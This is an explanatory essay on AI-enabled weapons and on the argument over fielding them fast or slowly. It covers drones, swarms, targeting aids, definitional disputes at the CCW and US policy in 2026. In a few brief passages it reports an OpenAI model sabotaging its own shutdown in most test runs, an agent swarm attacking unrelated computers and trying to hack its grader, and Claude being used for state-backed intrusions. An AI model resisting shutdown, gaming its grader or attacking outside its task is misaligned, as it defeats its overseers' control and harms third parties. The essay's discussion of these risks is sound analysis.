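# AI-powered weapons, rogue states and the case for slow, deliberate development

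## What AI-enabled weapons are and why they might be hard to defend against

An AI-enabled weapon is a weapon, or a system that directs weapons, that uses machine learning to help find targets, choose among them, guide the weapon or plan attacks. Machine learning software derives its rules from examples. After engineers train it on thousands of labelled pictures of tanks, it can pick out tanks in unlabelled pictures. Armies have used computers to plan and aim for decades, but the recent surge in military AI dates from about 2017, when the US Department of Defense started Project Maven to analyse battlefield data with machine learning and China published a national plan for AI. By 2023 the world's armed forces were spending roughly $9.2 billion a year on AI, double the year before, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper by a Harvard study group.

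The name covers very different things, and a policy that slows one of them may not touch another.

### Five uses of AI in war

The simplest use of AI is to steer a drone over the last stretch of its flight. A pilot flies a typical small attack drone by watching its video over a radio link, and defenders place jammers near likely targets to block that link with radio noise. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), a Norwegian report on Ukraine's drones, describes drones that a pilot still flies by hand for most of the way. Near the end, a neural network (a machine-learning program, here one that recognises objects in the camera image) takes over and guides the drone into the target. The jammer may still cut the link, but by then the drone no longer needs it.

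AI can also coordinate many drones at once. If each drone needs its own pilot, an army can't fly more drones than it has trained pilots. Software removes that limit by dividing up a search area, passing on what each drone detects and assigning targets. Israel's armed forces flew an AI-guided swarm over Gaza in May 2021.

A third use is recommending targets. Decision-support systems, as soldiers call them, propose targets or courses of action to a human commander. Maven is the best-known example. Its neural networks search more imagery than any team of analysts could watch, and they mark and classify possible targets. Maven doesn't fire weapons, but its output influences what the people who fire them look at.

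AI can also find and exploit flaws in software, with code as the weapon. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Claude did most of the work of probing networks and writing the code to break in, and a few break-ins succeeded.

Finally, AI can help design weapons. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American firm, reported that they had reversed one setting in a program that searches for new medicines, so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. The program produced 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX, in under six hours. The researchers made none of them, and making and delivering a chemical weapon is much harder than designing one.

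Using AI for hacking or molecular design takes mainly a computer and a capable model, rather than the aircraft, sensors and soldiers needed for drones and target lists. Civilian companies build most of these computers and models.

### Who chooses the target

Military writers sort weapons by the human's role in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding whether to attack it and attacking it. With a human *in* the loop, a person picks each target, as the Ukrainian pilot does. With a human *on* the loop, the machine picks targets and fires while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx gun, which US warships have carried since around 1980, can work this way against incoming missiles, because the crew has only seconds to respond. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody acts after launch. Israel's Harpy drone, in service since the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects a radar transmitter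 and then dives on it.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Harpy meets this definition without machine learning, because it only has to follow a radar beam to its source. Maven relies on machine learning but is not autonomous. The terms "AI-enabled" and "autonomous" therefore overlap but are not synonyms, and a rule about one may not cover the other.

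It is hard to establish how many weapons now hunt people or vehicles with no human involved. A senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told the magazine New Scientist in June 2026 that ten such drones had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier, but nobody has confirmed it. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. This does not establish whether any did so over Kyiv. The Ukrainian news agency's September article *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* (UNN) is more cautious, saying that AI helps drones and missiles navigate and recognise targets under jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, found no reports that the United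 States has deployed an offensive weapon of this kind, and no official statement ruling it out.

Tan also gives a case that is hard to categorize. A brigade sends a swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to hide. If the swarm then searches the area for single tanks, US policy does not settle whether a human has still chosen the targets, or whether the commander who approved the original attack would be accountable for an unlawful strike.

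### Why states do not agree on a definition

Diplomats have argued about this for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, its expert group adopted by consensus a description of a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by the human operating the system. The group's chair called this a "working characterization", according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. It is not a legal definition, and diplomats have disputed nearly every word of it.

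The chair's text of September 2025 covered only weapons that "select and engage" targets. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter from a disarmament group, lists the choice of functions among the most debated issues of that session. By December the draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), also included "identify". Adding a verb can narrow the class of weapons covered, because a weapon must then perform one more task on its own to qualify. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) treats selecting a target without a human as the core feature.

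The chair put on record a distinction about what counts as selecting targets. The people planning an attack can pick out a group of targets themselves, such as one particular formation, or they can name a category and leave the machine to decide which objects belong to it. A swarm ordered to attack "any armoured vehicle" is doing the selecting itself, so it fits the description. Tan's scattered tanks don't fit clearly into either case.

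The phrase "operating together" replaced "functionally integrated", which may widen what counts as part of a weapon. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that a military weather station can help a missile battery without the battery needing it. The old wording excluded such a station, but the new wording depends on what a combination is capable of, so sensors and analysis software might count as parts of a weapon merely because they could feed data to one. States might then have to review them legally. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, had concluded from an earlier draft that decision-support systems fell outside the definition. On Sari's reading, software like Maven would remain outside it while informing human pilots but might fall within it once it feeds data to an autonomous drone.

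A later treaty could restrict whatever the definition covers, so a state that makes or wants such weapons has reason to keep the definition narrow. France has applied the term only to machines that can change their own rules of engagement, which would exclude Harpy and probably everything else now in service. The US definition, in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, covers any weapon that selects and engages targets by itself after activation. But the directive also calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Tan notes that US diplomats described this phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague.

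States could agree in September partly because the text was not binding. Turkey accepted it on the understanding that it created no new obligations and was not a step towards a treaty. At a meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how humans keep control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, and asked for negotiations on a binding protocol. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that the November conference instead agreed only to keep talking until 2028.

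### Rogue states and armed groups

"Rogue state" is a political label with no legal standing. US officials adopted it after the Cold War, when American defence planning no longer centred on the Soviet Union and inspectors had just uncovered a secret nuclear programme in Iraq. In 1994 Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, named five "backlash states" in Foreign Affairs: Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. "Rogue" became the lasting term for a government that represses its people, sponsors terrorism, seeks nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and ignores international norms. Officials have at times added Syria, Sudan and Afghanistan under the Taliban. The State Department switched to "states of concern" in 2000, but the Bush administration soon revived "rogue", and in 2002 President Bush called Iraq, Iran and North Korea an "axis of evil".

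Critics object that there is no test for which states count as "rogue". Cuba was on Lake's list without a nuclear programme. Pakistan was not, and it stayed off later lists even though it tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and its best-known nuclear scientist sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Some critics, including Noam Chomsky, have applied the label to the United States. The most relevant objection for weapons policy is about deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening to punish it. "Rogue" suggests a government that threats cannot restrain, but the evidence for this is mixed at best. Iraq did not use its chemical weapons against the American-led coalition in 1991, and Libya bargained away its weapons programmes in 2003. In arguments about AI, the label usually means a government that others see as hostile, bound by few rules and hard to deter, though Russia,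 the source of most of the drones described here, was never on the 1990s list.

Armed groups such as the Houthis in Yemen or Islamic State may be harder to deter than a state, which has a capital, an army and an economy that an enemy can threaten. They may have little that they mind losing, and they may hide among people whom the victim does not want to harm. They also usually lack laboratories, test ranges and steady money, so they depend on what they can buy, copy or receive from a sponsor. According to the Belfer Center paper, freely available AI models let such groups do more damage, but it gives no example of this.

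### Attack, defence and the security dilemma

The offence–defence balance is how easy attack is relative to defence. Analysts often measure it with the cost-exchange ratio, which is the defender's spending divided by the attacker's. If a drone costs one unit and the missile that reliably stops it costs ten, the ratio is ten, and the attacker has the financial advantage even if no drone gets through. The ratio is a crude guide because a rich defender can sustain a high one for a while, and stopping a drone headed for a power station is worth many times the drone's price.

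In a security dilemma, the measures one state takes for its own safety make other states feel less safe, so they arm in turn. This can happen even if no state wants a war. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI makes them harder to tell apart, because software that steers a drone into a tank can, with different training, steer an interceptor into a drone. A neighbouring state that counts drone factories still cannot see which software the drones will run.

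### What might make these weapons hard to stop

People who expect attack to gain from AI point to five properties, and AI contributes to them very unequally.

AI-enabled drones are cheap mostly because they use commercial motors, cameras and chips. AI helps a little, because a cheap drone that can navigate by itself can do some of the work of an expensive missile. Low prices let an attacker send many drones at once. A defence can engage only so many targets at a time, so an attacker who sends more than that saturates it, and the surplus gets through. Coordination software makes this easier, and the Belfer Center paper forecasts that networked swarms will deceive and overwhelm even the best defences.

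AI's clearest contribution is resistance to jamming. It can take over when a drone's radio link fails, and it can replace satellite navigation, which defenders also jam. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reports that Russia's long-range Geran drones can compare the ground below with stored pictures of the terrain. A drone that navigates this way does not depend on a signal that defenders could jam. Drones can also resist jamming without AI. Both armies in Ukraine fly some that trail a thin optical cable, which radio jammers cannot disrupt.

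Software can go from detection to attack faster than a human staff can, which leaves the other side less time to react. The weapon itself can also fly faster. *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* (Altman, 2026) reports that the Geran-4's jet engine gives it the speed and altitude to evade the cheap interceptors on which Ukraine relies. Defenders adapt too. Kryzhanivska reports that a Ukrainian laser has now shot down a jet-powered Geran.

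It can also be hard to work out who carried out an attack, and a threat of retaliation is much less effective when the attacker can't be identified. A drone with no radio link gives no signal to trace back to an operator, and an intruder in a computer network can route an attack through other countries. This problem existed before AI. After drones and cruise missiles hit Saudi oil plants in September 2019, the Houthis claimed the attack, the United States blamed Iran, and Iran denied it.

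### The dispute, and what "slow down" can refer to

Some argue that a country that does not build AI-enabled weapons quickly will be defenceless against those that do. Others argue that haste creates weapons that spread to rogue states and armed groups and are hard to defend against, so careful pacing and safeguards offer better protection.

"Slow down" can refer to fielding weapons, which means buying them, issuing them to units and using them. It can also refer to the earlier research and testing, or to general-purpose AI models, especially frontier models (the most capable at a given time) and open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify). A government could slow one of these without slowing the others. For example, it could keep all its autonomous drones in testing while companies in the country publish models that help people break into computers.

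## The case for moving fast

People who want armed forces to move fast are mostly talking about fielding weapons. Some make the same case for frontier models, because militaries now use models from civilian companies to list targets and plan operations. At its strongest, the argument runs:

1. Rivals and rogue states will build these weapons whatever other countries do.
2. A military without AI cannot match the speed or the numbers of a military that has it.
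3. Armed forces become skilled with AI only by fielding it and using it.
4. So delay is a larger risk than fielding weapons that still have faults.

If rivals will build the weapons anyway, a country that pauses alone only weakens itself. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on her own site, the commentator Frost (2026) expects neither China nor Russia to slow down because of Western worries. Her subtitle includes the phrase "strategic disarmament". Michèle Flournoy, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, writes in her essay *AI Is Already at War* (2023) that nobody could stop American AI research even if they wanted to, because the mathematics is public, the skills have spread widely and there is a lot of money to be made.

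The claim about speed rests on how quickly a military staff can choose targets with AI. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 American air campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Maven, with Anthropic's model Claude running inside it, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts this at more than twice the tempo of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A force that can work this fast may strike again before its enemy has recovered.

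The claim about numbers mostly concerns China. Ferguson (2026) points out in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that the United States relies on very expensive crewed ships and aircraft, and on missiles that cost millions of dollars each and are made in hundreds or thousands a year. China is far ahead in mass-producing drones and robots. Flournoy applies this to a war over Taiwan, where China would fight close to home and the United States would have to send fewer units a long way. Swarms of cheap drones, with one operator per swarm, could make up some of the difference.

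The claim about skill comes largely from the war in Ukraine, where each side keeps changing its drones and jammers in response to the other's. An army that uses its drones only on a test range never faces an enemy trying to defeat them. *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that adoption will decide which military wins the AI race between the United States and China. On this view, learning to fight with AI models matters more than inventing the best one.

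### The strategy of January 2026

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, turned the argument into policy in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), a memorandum dated 9 January. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) He presented it three days later at SpaceX's launch site in Texas, as Machi (2026) reported in *Pentagon Reveals New AI 'Acceleration' Strategy*.

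Hegseth writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future "and therefore speed wins". He adds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what the people responsible for it intend. A badly aligned targeting program might carry out its instructions in a way its commander never wanted. Hegseth does not define alignment or estimate either risk.

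The department's Chief Digital and AI Office must arrange with suppliers for military users to get the newest frontier models within 30 days of public release. A supplier's ability to meet this deadline becomes a main criterion for buying its models. The rule covers general-purpose models, not drones or missiles, but the Iran campaign showed how directly such a model can contribute to targeting.

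Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning the department's own rules rather than laws passed by Congress. His list of "blockers" includes limits on data sharing, contracting rules, the security approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks, and testing and certification. He wants officials to weigh the risks "as if we were at war".

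Suppliers lose some control too. Within 180 days, every contract for AI services had to include "any lawful use" language, so that a company's terms of service could not forbid a legal military use. Anthropic had refused to drop two such limits, on lethal autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. Nguyen and Horowitz recount in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. By Kane and Chaudhry's account, the number of companies with frontier models cleared for the most secret networks rose from one to eight on 1 May. Vinh Nguyen, a former head of responsible AI at the National Security Agency (NSA), thinks the dispute left open the main question of who decides what counts as lawful, which could be the company, the executive, the courts or Congress.

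Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" are meant to show the new tempo. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with AI. Agent Network develops AI agents (programs that complete multi-step tasks on their own) for work ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years". The department ranks its AI projects by speed and impact, and it bases future funding mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for their missions. Hegseth does not ask for a measure of how often a system picks the wrong target. The first demonstration of each project was due by July. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed the deadline and had not commented on the projects' status by mid-August.

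### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June President Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies and the rest of the national security bureaucracy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a Biden administration memorandum and set out four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Adoption requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and give their staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay". Adaptation means using commercial or open-source AI from many suppliers where possible.

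*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, describes the memorandum's references to constitutional rights as lip service. Trump did discard some safeguards. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), a summary by the staff of Small Wars Journal, lists several layers of review before deployment among them. But he also imposed duties that the title of EPIC's article doesn't mention.

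The memorandum's assurance provisions require agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines a reliable system as one that performs as required under given conditions, and a robust system as one that keeps working in circumstances its makers did not intend it for. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's behaviour towards chosen objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor the system and correct it. Agencies must also test and evaluate their systems and give priority to research on these four qualities.

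The defence secretary and the intelligence chiefs had 120 days, until early October, to write a joint strategy for managing AI risks and submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. The memorandum also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

Kane and Chaudhry, who want more testing capacity, object that Trump designated no office or funds for the assurance work. They are right about the funds. Trump did name the officials who must write the test methods, but not who should run the tests day to day. The Pentagon's main office for independent testing may struggle to do this work, since Hegseth cut its staff by roughly half in May 2025. The 30-day deadline for new models comes from Hegseth's January memorandum, though Kane and Chaudhry attribute it to NSPM-11.

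The policy assumes, as Small Wars Journal points out, that speed and safety can be "parallel processes rather than sequential gates". A gate would keep a system out of use if it failed testing, but when testing runs in parallel, soldiers may already be using the system when the results come in. No clause of NSPM-11 plainly requires a system to pass testing before it is used. The order of events also suggests that testing is not a gate, because the 30-day rule for models came five months before Trump asked for common test methods.

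What the memorandum calls assurance covers suppliers as well as faults. Companies must not be able to disable, degrade or substantially change a system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, but can grant exceptions for up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that all four pillars will become contract requirements. The same contracts that require speed would then require reliability and control, and a supplier could lose business for neglecting them.

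Michael Horowitz, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon under Biden, sees more continuity than change in NSPM-11. He approves of making commanders answerable for how they use AI, and he thinks the ordered update of Directive 3000.09, the rule on autonomous weapons, is common sense. But he questions whether anyone will trust this administration to carry out the accountability provisions. Small Wars Journal notes that the memorandum creates no dedicated body to enforce them.

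### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. It would be the twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). A combatant command directs forces from the army, navy and other services in one region or for one kind of task, while the services normally buy the equipment and train the people. The new command would have "service-like authorities", so it could also do some of the services' work. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component of the command.

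Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes Hegseth's view that the lesson of Ukraine is to have a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", rather than any one type of drone. If the people who fly the drones also influence what the military buys, a fault they find in the field can lead to a new version sooner, which would speed up both research and fielding.

A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the Autonomous Warfare Command, with a target date of 1 October 2027. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes a 30 November memo requiring the Pentagon to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Creating a combatant command of this kind takes legislation, but the team's leaders wrote that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. They also tasked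 the command with "winning the cost exchange" between attacker and defender.

Hegseth named the project after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger, heavily armoured French army. Vincent points out that France went on to win the war.

### Where supporters of speed disagree

They disagree most sharply about testing, which Hegseth lists among the things that can hold a military back but Flournoy thinks a military needs in order to stay fast. She argues that the first time an AI system does something terrible in battle, soldiers will stop trusting it and politicians may ban it. So she wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster while also spending more on safety research, strengthening its testing and making suppliers disclose where their training data came from. She wants safety standards to stay very high where AI plays a part in the use of force. Flournoy discloses that she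 has advised Shield AI and Rhombus Power, two companies whose AI the American military uses.

Support for moving fast extends beyond the Trump administration. In May 2023, under Biden, the Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, answered "No" to the idea of a six-month pause, as Demarest (2023) reported in *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*. The best-known pause proposal at the time covered the training of frontier models, not the fielding of weapons.

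Frost's talk of disarmament is also milder than it sounds. She opposes stopping development, but she wants engineers to limit what AI agents can reach, log what the agents do and require a human's approval for consequential actions, all before deployment. And "disarmament" is a strong word for a delay. A country that disarms gives up weapons it has, whereas one that tests a new drone for six more months gets that drone six months later. How much the delay weakens it depends on what its rivals can do in the meantime.

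Supporters of speed also disagree about whether to negotiate. Flournoy wants talks with China and heavy penalties for states that break agreed rules. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject any treaty. Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia, they argue that inspectors can count missiles but cannot inspect AI the same way, because one model can do legal work and help with a cyberattack without any visible change. They also say that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty while China would cheat. They conclude that the United States should go "as quickly as possible" and use its own export controls to deny advanced chips to China and its allies.

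Two parts of their article fit this conclusion badly. They recount a test in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when nobody had explicitly told it to allow one, and they draw the lesson that controlling the spread of such technology is extremely important. More speed does not obviously help with that. They also show in detail how chips and models leak to China despite the controls they rely on. (By their own account, Claude wrote most of the section that contains both passages.)

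Anthropic wants democracies to lead in AI partly so that companies have time to be careful. Its policy paper on frontier models, *2028* (2026), argues that the United States could secure an advantage of 12 to 24 months, mainly by closing the gaps in chip controls and stopping Chinese laboratories from training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). If the two countries were about level, Anthropic expects that companies would feel pressure to release models without adequate safety checks and that governments would hesitate to regulate them. The company supports safety talks with China, which it thinks would go best from a position of strength. Anthropic would gain commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, but its argument doesn't depend on that.

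Under Anthropic's plan, a country can extend its lead by slowing its competitors as well as by moving faster itself. If chip controls work, it could take longer over testing and still stay ahead. Hegseth's memorandum makes no allowance for this extra testing time.

### The premises that need evidence

Few people doubt that rivals are building AI-enabled weapons. It is much harder to show that they would build them just as fast whatever others do, and some of the evidence against this comes from people who favor moving fast. Anthropic says Chinese models are close to American ones partly because of distillation and smuggled American chips. If that is right, a new American model may speed up Chinese development as well. China's intentions are a separate matter, and they affect whether it would show restraint if others did. Showing that rogue states would build these weapons just as fast regardless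 requires evidence about what they can build themselves and what they can only copy or buy.

AI makes military operations faster, but it is not clear what that speed achieves. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) study of the barriers to military AI, by a former army aviation officer, finds that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American air strikes in Iran without bringing strategic success. One campaign can't settle the question, because campaigns fail for many reasons and AI might matter more between evenly matched forces. Flournoy's prediction that the first military to master AI will gain "exponential advances" remains unproven.

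Deploying a system teaches militaries things that testing cannot, though it may not do so reliably. India deployed an AI air-defence system called Akashteer in 2024 before it had finished writing the procedures for using it. *AI on the Frontline*, a policy memo from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, reports that this brought a short-term advantage but that doctrine did not keep up. It would help to know whether units that receive a system early end up using it better than units that receive it later, after more testing.

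Even if all of this is true, it doesn't establish that delay is the larger risk. To establish that, we would have to compare what a country loses by fielding a weapon some months late with what it loses by fielding one that fails, or one that an enemy captures and copies. The answer could easily differ between a jam-resistant drone for an army already at war and a targeting model for a country at peace, but Hegseth's memorandum applies one answer to both.

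## The case for slow, deliberate development

People who favor slow development give three reasons, which they often treat as one. A leading military power may end up facing cheap copies of its own inventions. Rushed weapons may fail. And a country that races may provoke its rivals into racing too. Any of these could be true without the others, and they call for different policies.

### The copying argument

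Inventing a weapon usually costs much more than reproducing it. The inventor pays for the designs that don't work. A follower already knows the weapon works and can buy the same parts, take apart a captured example, hire someone who worked on it or steal the files. The difference can be enormous with software, because a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train costs almost nothing to copy.

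Copies of AI-powered weapons do the most harm to countries that were already ahead. A rich country has more power stations, ports and data centres for an enemy to hit, and its armed forces get much of their strength from equipment that poorer enemies can't afford, such as aircraft carriers. A cheap weapon that can cripple a carrier takes away some of that advantage. If the rich country paid for the research that made the weapon cheap, it has spent money on making itself weaker. On this argument, it would do better to develop such weapons slowly and have its defences ready before anyone can copy them. Some of the scientists who urged President Nixon to give up biological weapons in 1969 reasoned similarly.

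Delaying a new weapon can mean that a defence is ready by the time a hostile state copies it. Suppose the leading state fields a new kind of drone swarm in year 2, a hostile state needs three more years to copy it, and a reliable defence will be ready in year 7. The copies appear in year 5, so the leading state is exposed for two years. If it fields the swarm in year 4 instead, the copies appear in year 7, when the defence is ready.

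Delaying the swarm helps only if the defence still arrives in year 7. If the same engineers work on both projects, or if nobody pays for a defence until the threat is visible, the defence is also delayed by two years and the leader gains nothing. Delay also helps less if the hostile state would have built the swarm by itself in year 6, because waiting then shortens the exposure only from two years to one. In either case the leader does without its swarm for two years, the drawback that supporters of speed emphasize.

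The copying argument can conflict with the other two reasons for going slowly. More testing is the natural remedy for weapons that fail, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying them, and a reliable weapon is more useful to a thief than an unreliable one. Secrecy makes copying harder, but rivals who don't know what the leader has may assume the worst.

### The Kalashnikovs of tomorrow

The best-known warning about the spread of autonomous weapons is the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks. AI researchers presented the letter at a conference on 28 July 2015. A copy from Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign for a ban, gives a total of 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from AI and robotics researchers. The signatories include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk, and Stuart Russell, co-author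 of the standard AI textbook.

The signatories predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", after the Soviet rifle that dozens of countries have manufactured and armed groups all over the world use. Autonomous weapons don't need expensive, hard-to-obtain materials like the enriched uranium or plutonium in a nuclear weapon, so the signatories expected every significant military power to mass-produce them. After that it would be "only a matter of time" before they reached the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords, who wouldn't have to build their own.

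The comparison between drones and Kalashnikovs is only partly apt, because a Kalashnikov from 1960 can still kill people today, whereas a drone design in Ukraine goes out of date when the other side changes its jammers. Last year's drone might achieve little against the Ukrainian army, but an armed group could still use it to do a lot of damage in a city that has no jammers.

The signatories thought a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed ahead, so they wanted a rule for every country. They didn't make the full copying argument, that one country would be safer if it held back alone.

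In 2019, Daan Kayser made an argument closer to self-interest. He was the lead author of a report for PAX, a Dutch peace organization that lobbies companies not to make lethal AI. The report covered work on such weapons in seven countries and found "clear signs" that an arms race was starting. In Axios' *Avoiding the AI weapons race*, Kayser warned governments that the weapons they developed would spread widely and "also be used against you."

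That was a prediction, and the article's examples give it limited support. South Korea had automated border turrets that chose targets but waited for a human to approve the shot, and Israel flew autonomous patrol drones along the edge of Gaza. Both are examples of development rather than spread. China was selling stealth drones that it advertised as capable of autonomous air strikes, which is an example of spread, but through ordinary exports. A government can refuse to export a weapon and still field it quickly, so this kind of spread supports export controls more than slower development. Theft and capture are harder for the inventor to prevent.

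### Haste and provocation

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), worries more about the harm a country can do to itself by rushing. In *Killer Apps*, a 2019 essay for Foreign Affairs, he argued that the real danger for each country was the belief in a race, rather than falling behind in AI, because that belief would lead every country to rush unsafe systems into use and endanger itself as much as its opponents.

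Scharre told Axios that national security bureaucracies have strong incentives to stay ahead of others, and that in their hurry they may neglect research on safety and on protecting the software from hackers. The armed forces then get weapons that nobody has tested thoroughly, which may make decisions no one can explain or interact with other systems in ways no one foresaw. Scharre also worries that talk of an arms race can itself cause one. He is concerned with how fast countries field AI, and would be even if nobody could copy the technology.

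Scharre later told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that competition for speed might eventually force militaries to take humans out of the loop, though he thinks this will take decades.

A philosophical version of both worries comes from Regan and Davidovic (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*. Just war theory traditionally deals with when a state may go to war and how it may fight. Regan and Davidovic apply it to the period before a war, and they accept that a state may develop AI-enabled weapons to protect its people. But they think the state then has two obligations:

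1. Before it fields such a weapon, it must test the weapon's safety and reliability rigorously and review whether the weapon can comply with international law.
2. It must develop its weapons in a way that minimizes the risk of a security dilemma, which could lead other states to field their own weapons without enough testing.

Testing AI weapons is difficult because AI systems are often brittle, meaning they work badly outside the conditions they were built for, and operators may not notice when this happens. Many are also opaque, so a commander can't find out why the software recommended a target. And a weapon might face a practically endless variety of situations in a war. Regan and Davidovic therefore want testing to continue throughout a weapon's life, with some tests repeated whenever the weapon moves to a new environment. They also want testers to compare the weapon with alternatives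 that don't use AI.

Advocates of slow development recommend fielding weapons gradually, as hospitals let junior doctors take on riskier work as they gain experience. A military could approve a drone's navigation software first and let soldiers use it while testing continues on the software that picks targets. This partly answers the objection that armed forces learn by using their equipment, because soldiers start learning early with the functions that can do the least harm.

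To meet the second obligation, Regan and Davidovic argue, a state should avoid boasting that its AI will give it a decisive advantage or announcing that it is in an arms race. Hegseth's "speed wins" is more or less what they advise against. The state should also commit publicly to testing, explain in general terms how it tests, and perhaps tell other states how to keep an autonomous system within limits and shut it down safely. Regan and Davidovic concede that an enemy could use this information to make its own weapons more reliable, and they leave each state to weigh that risk against the risk of facing unsafe weapons. Someone worried mainly about copying would share much less, though a method for shutting down a drone is presumably less useful to an attacker than the software that guides it.

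### Amodei's essays on pacing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow the development of general-purpose frontier models, not drones or missiles, and wants the United States and other democracies to keep their lead. His essays of autumn 2026 are relevant because armed forces use these models, and because he is unusually specific about what the extra time is for.

He came to this view recently. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that much stronger action might become necessary, but that this would depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. He called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, criticized that passage as a decision to go on racing.

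By September, Amodei thought he had the evidence for changing course, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, which could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. Second, in what he calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that was equally misaligned could take over computers across the internet.

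He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each company with frontier models gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Some bank supervisors already work inside banks in this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
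3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Slower development would give researchers more time to work on alignment and on safeguards against misuse, and outside evaluators more time to confirm that both are adequate. Amodei thinks that even one or two more years before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers use the time well. He also thinks the public needs time to decide how it wants AI to be used.

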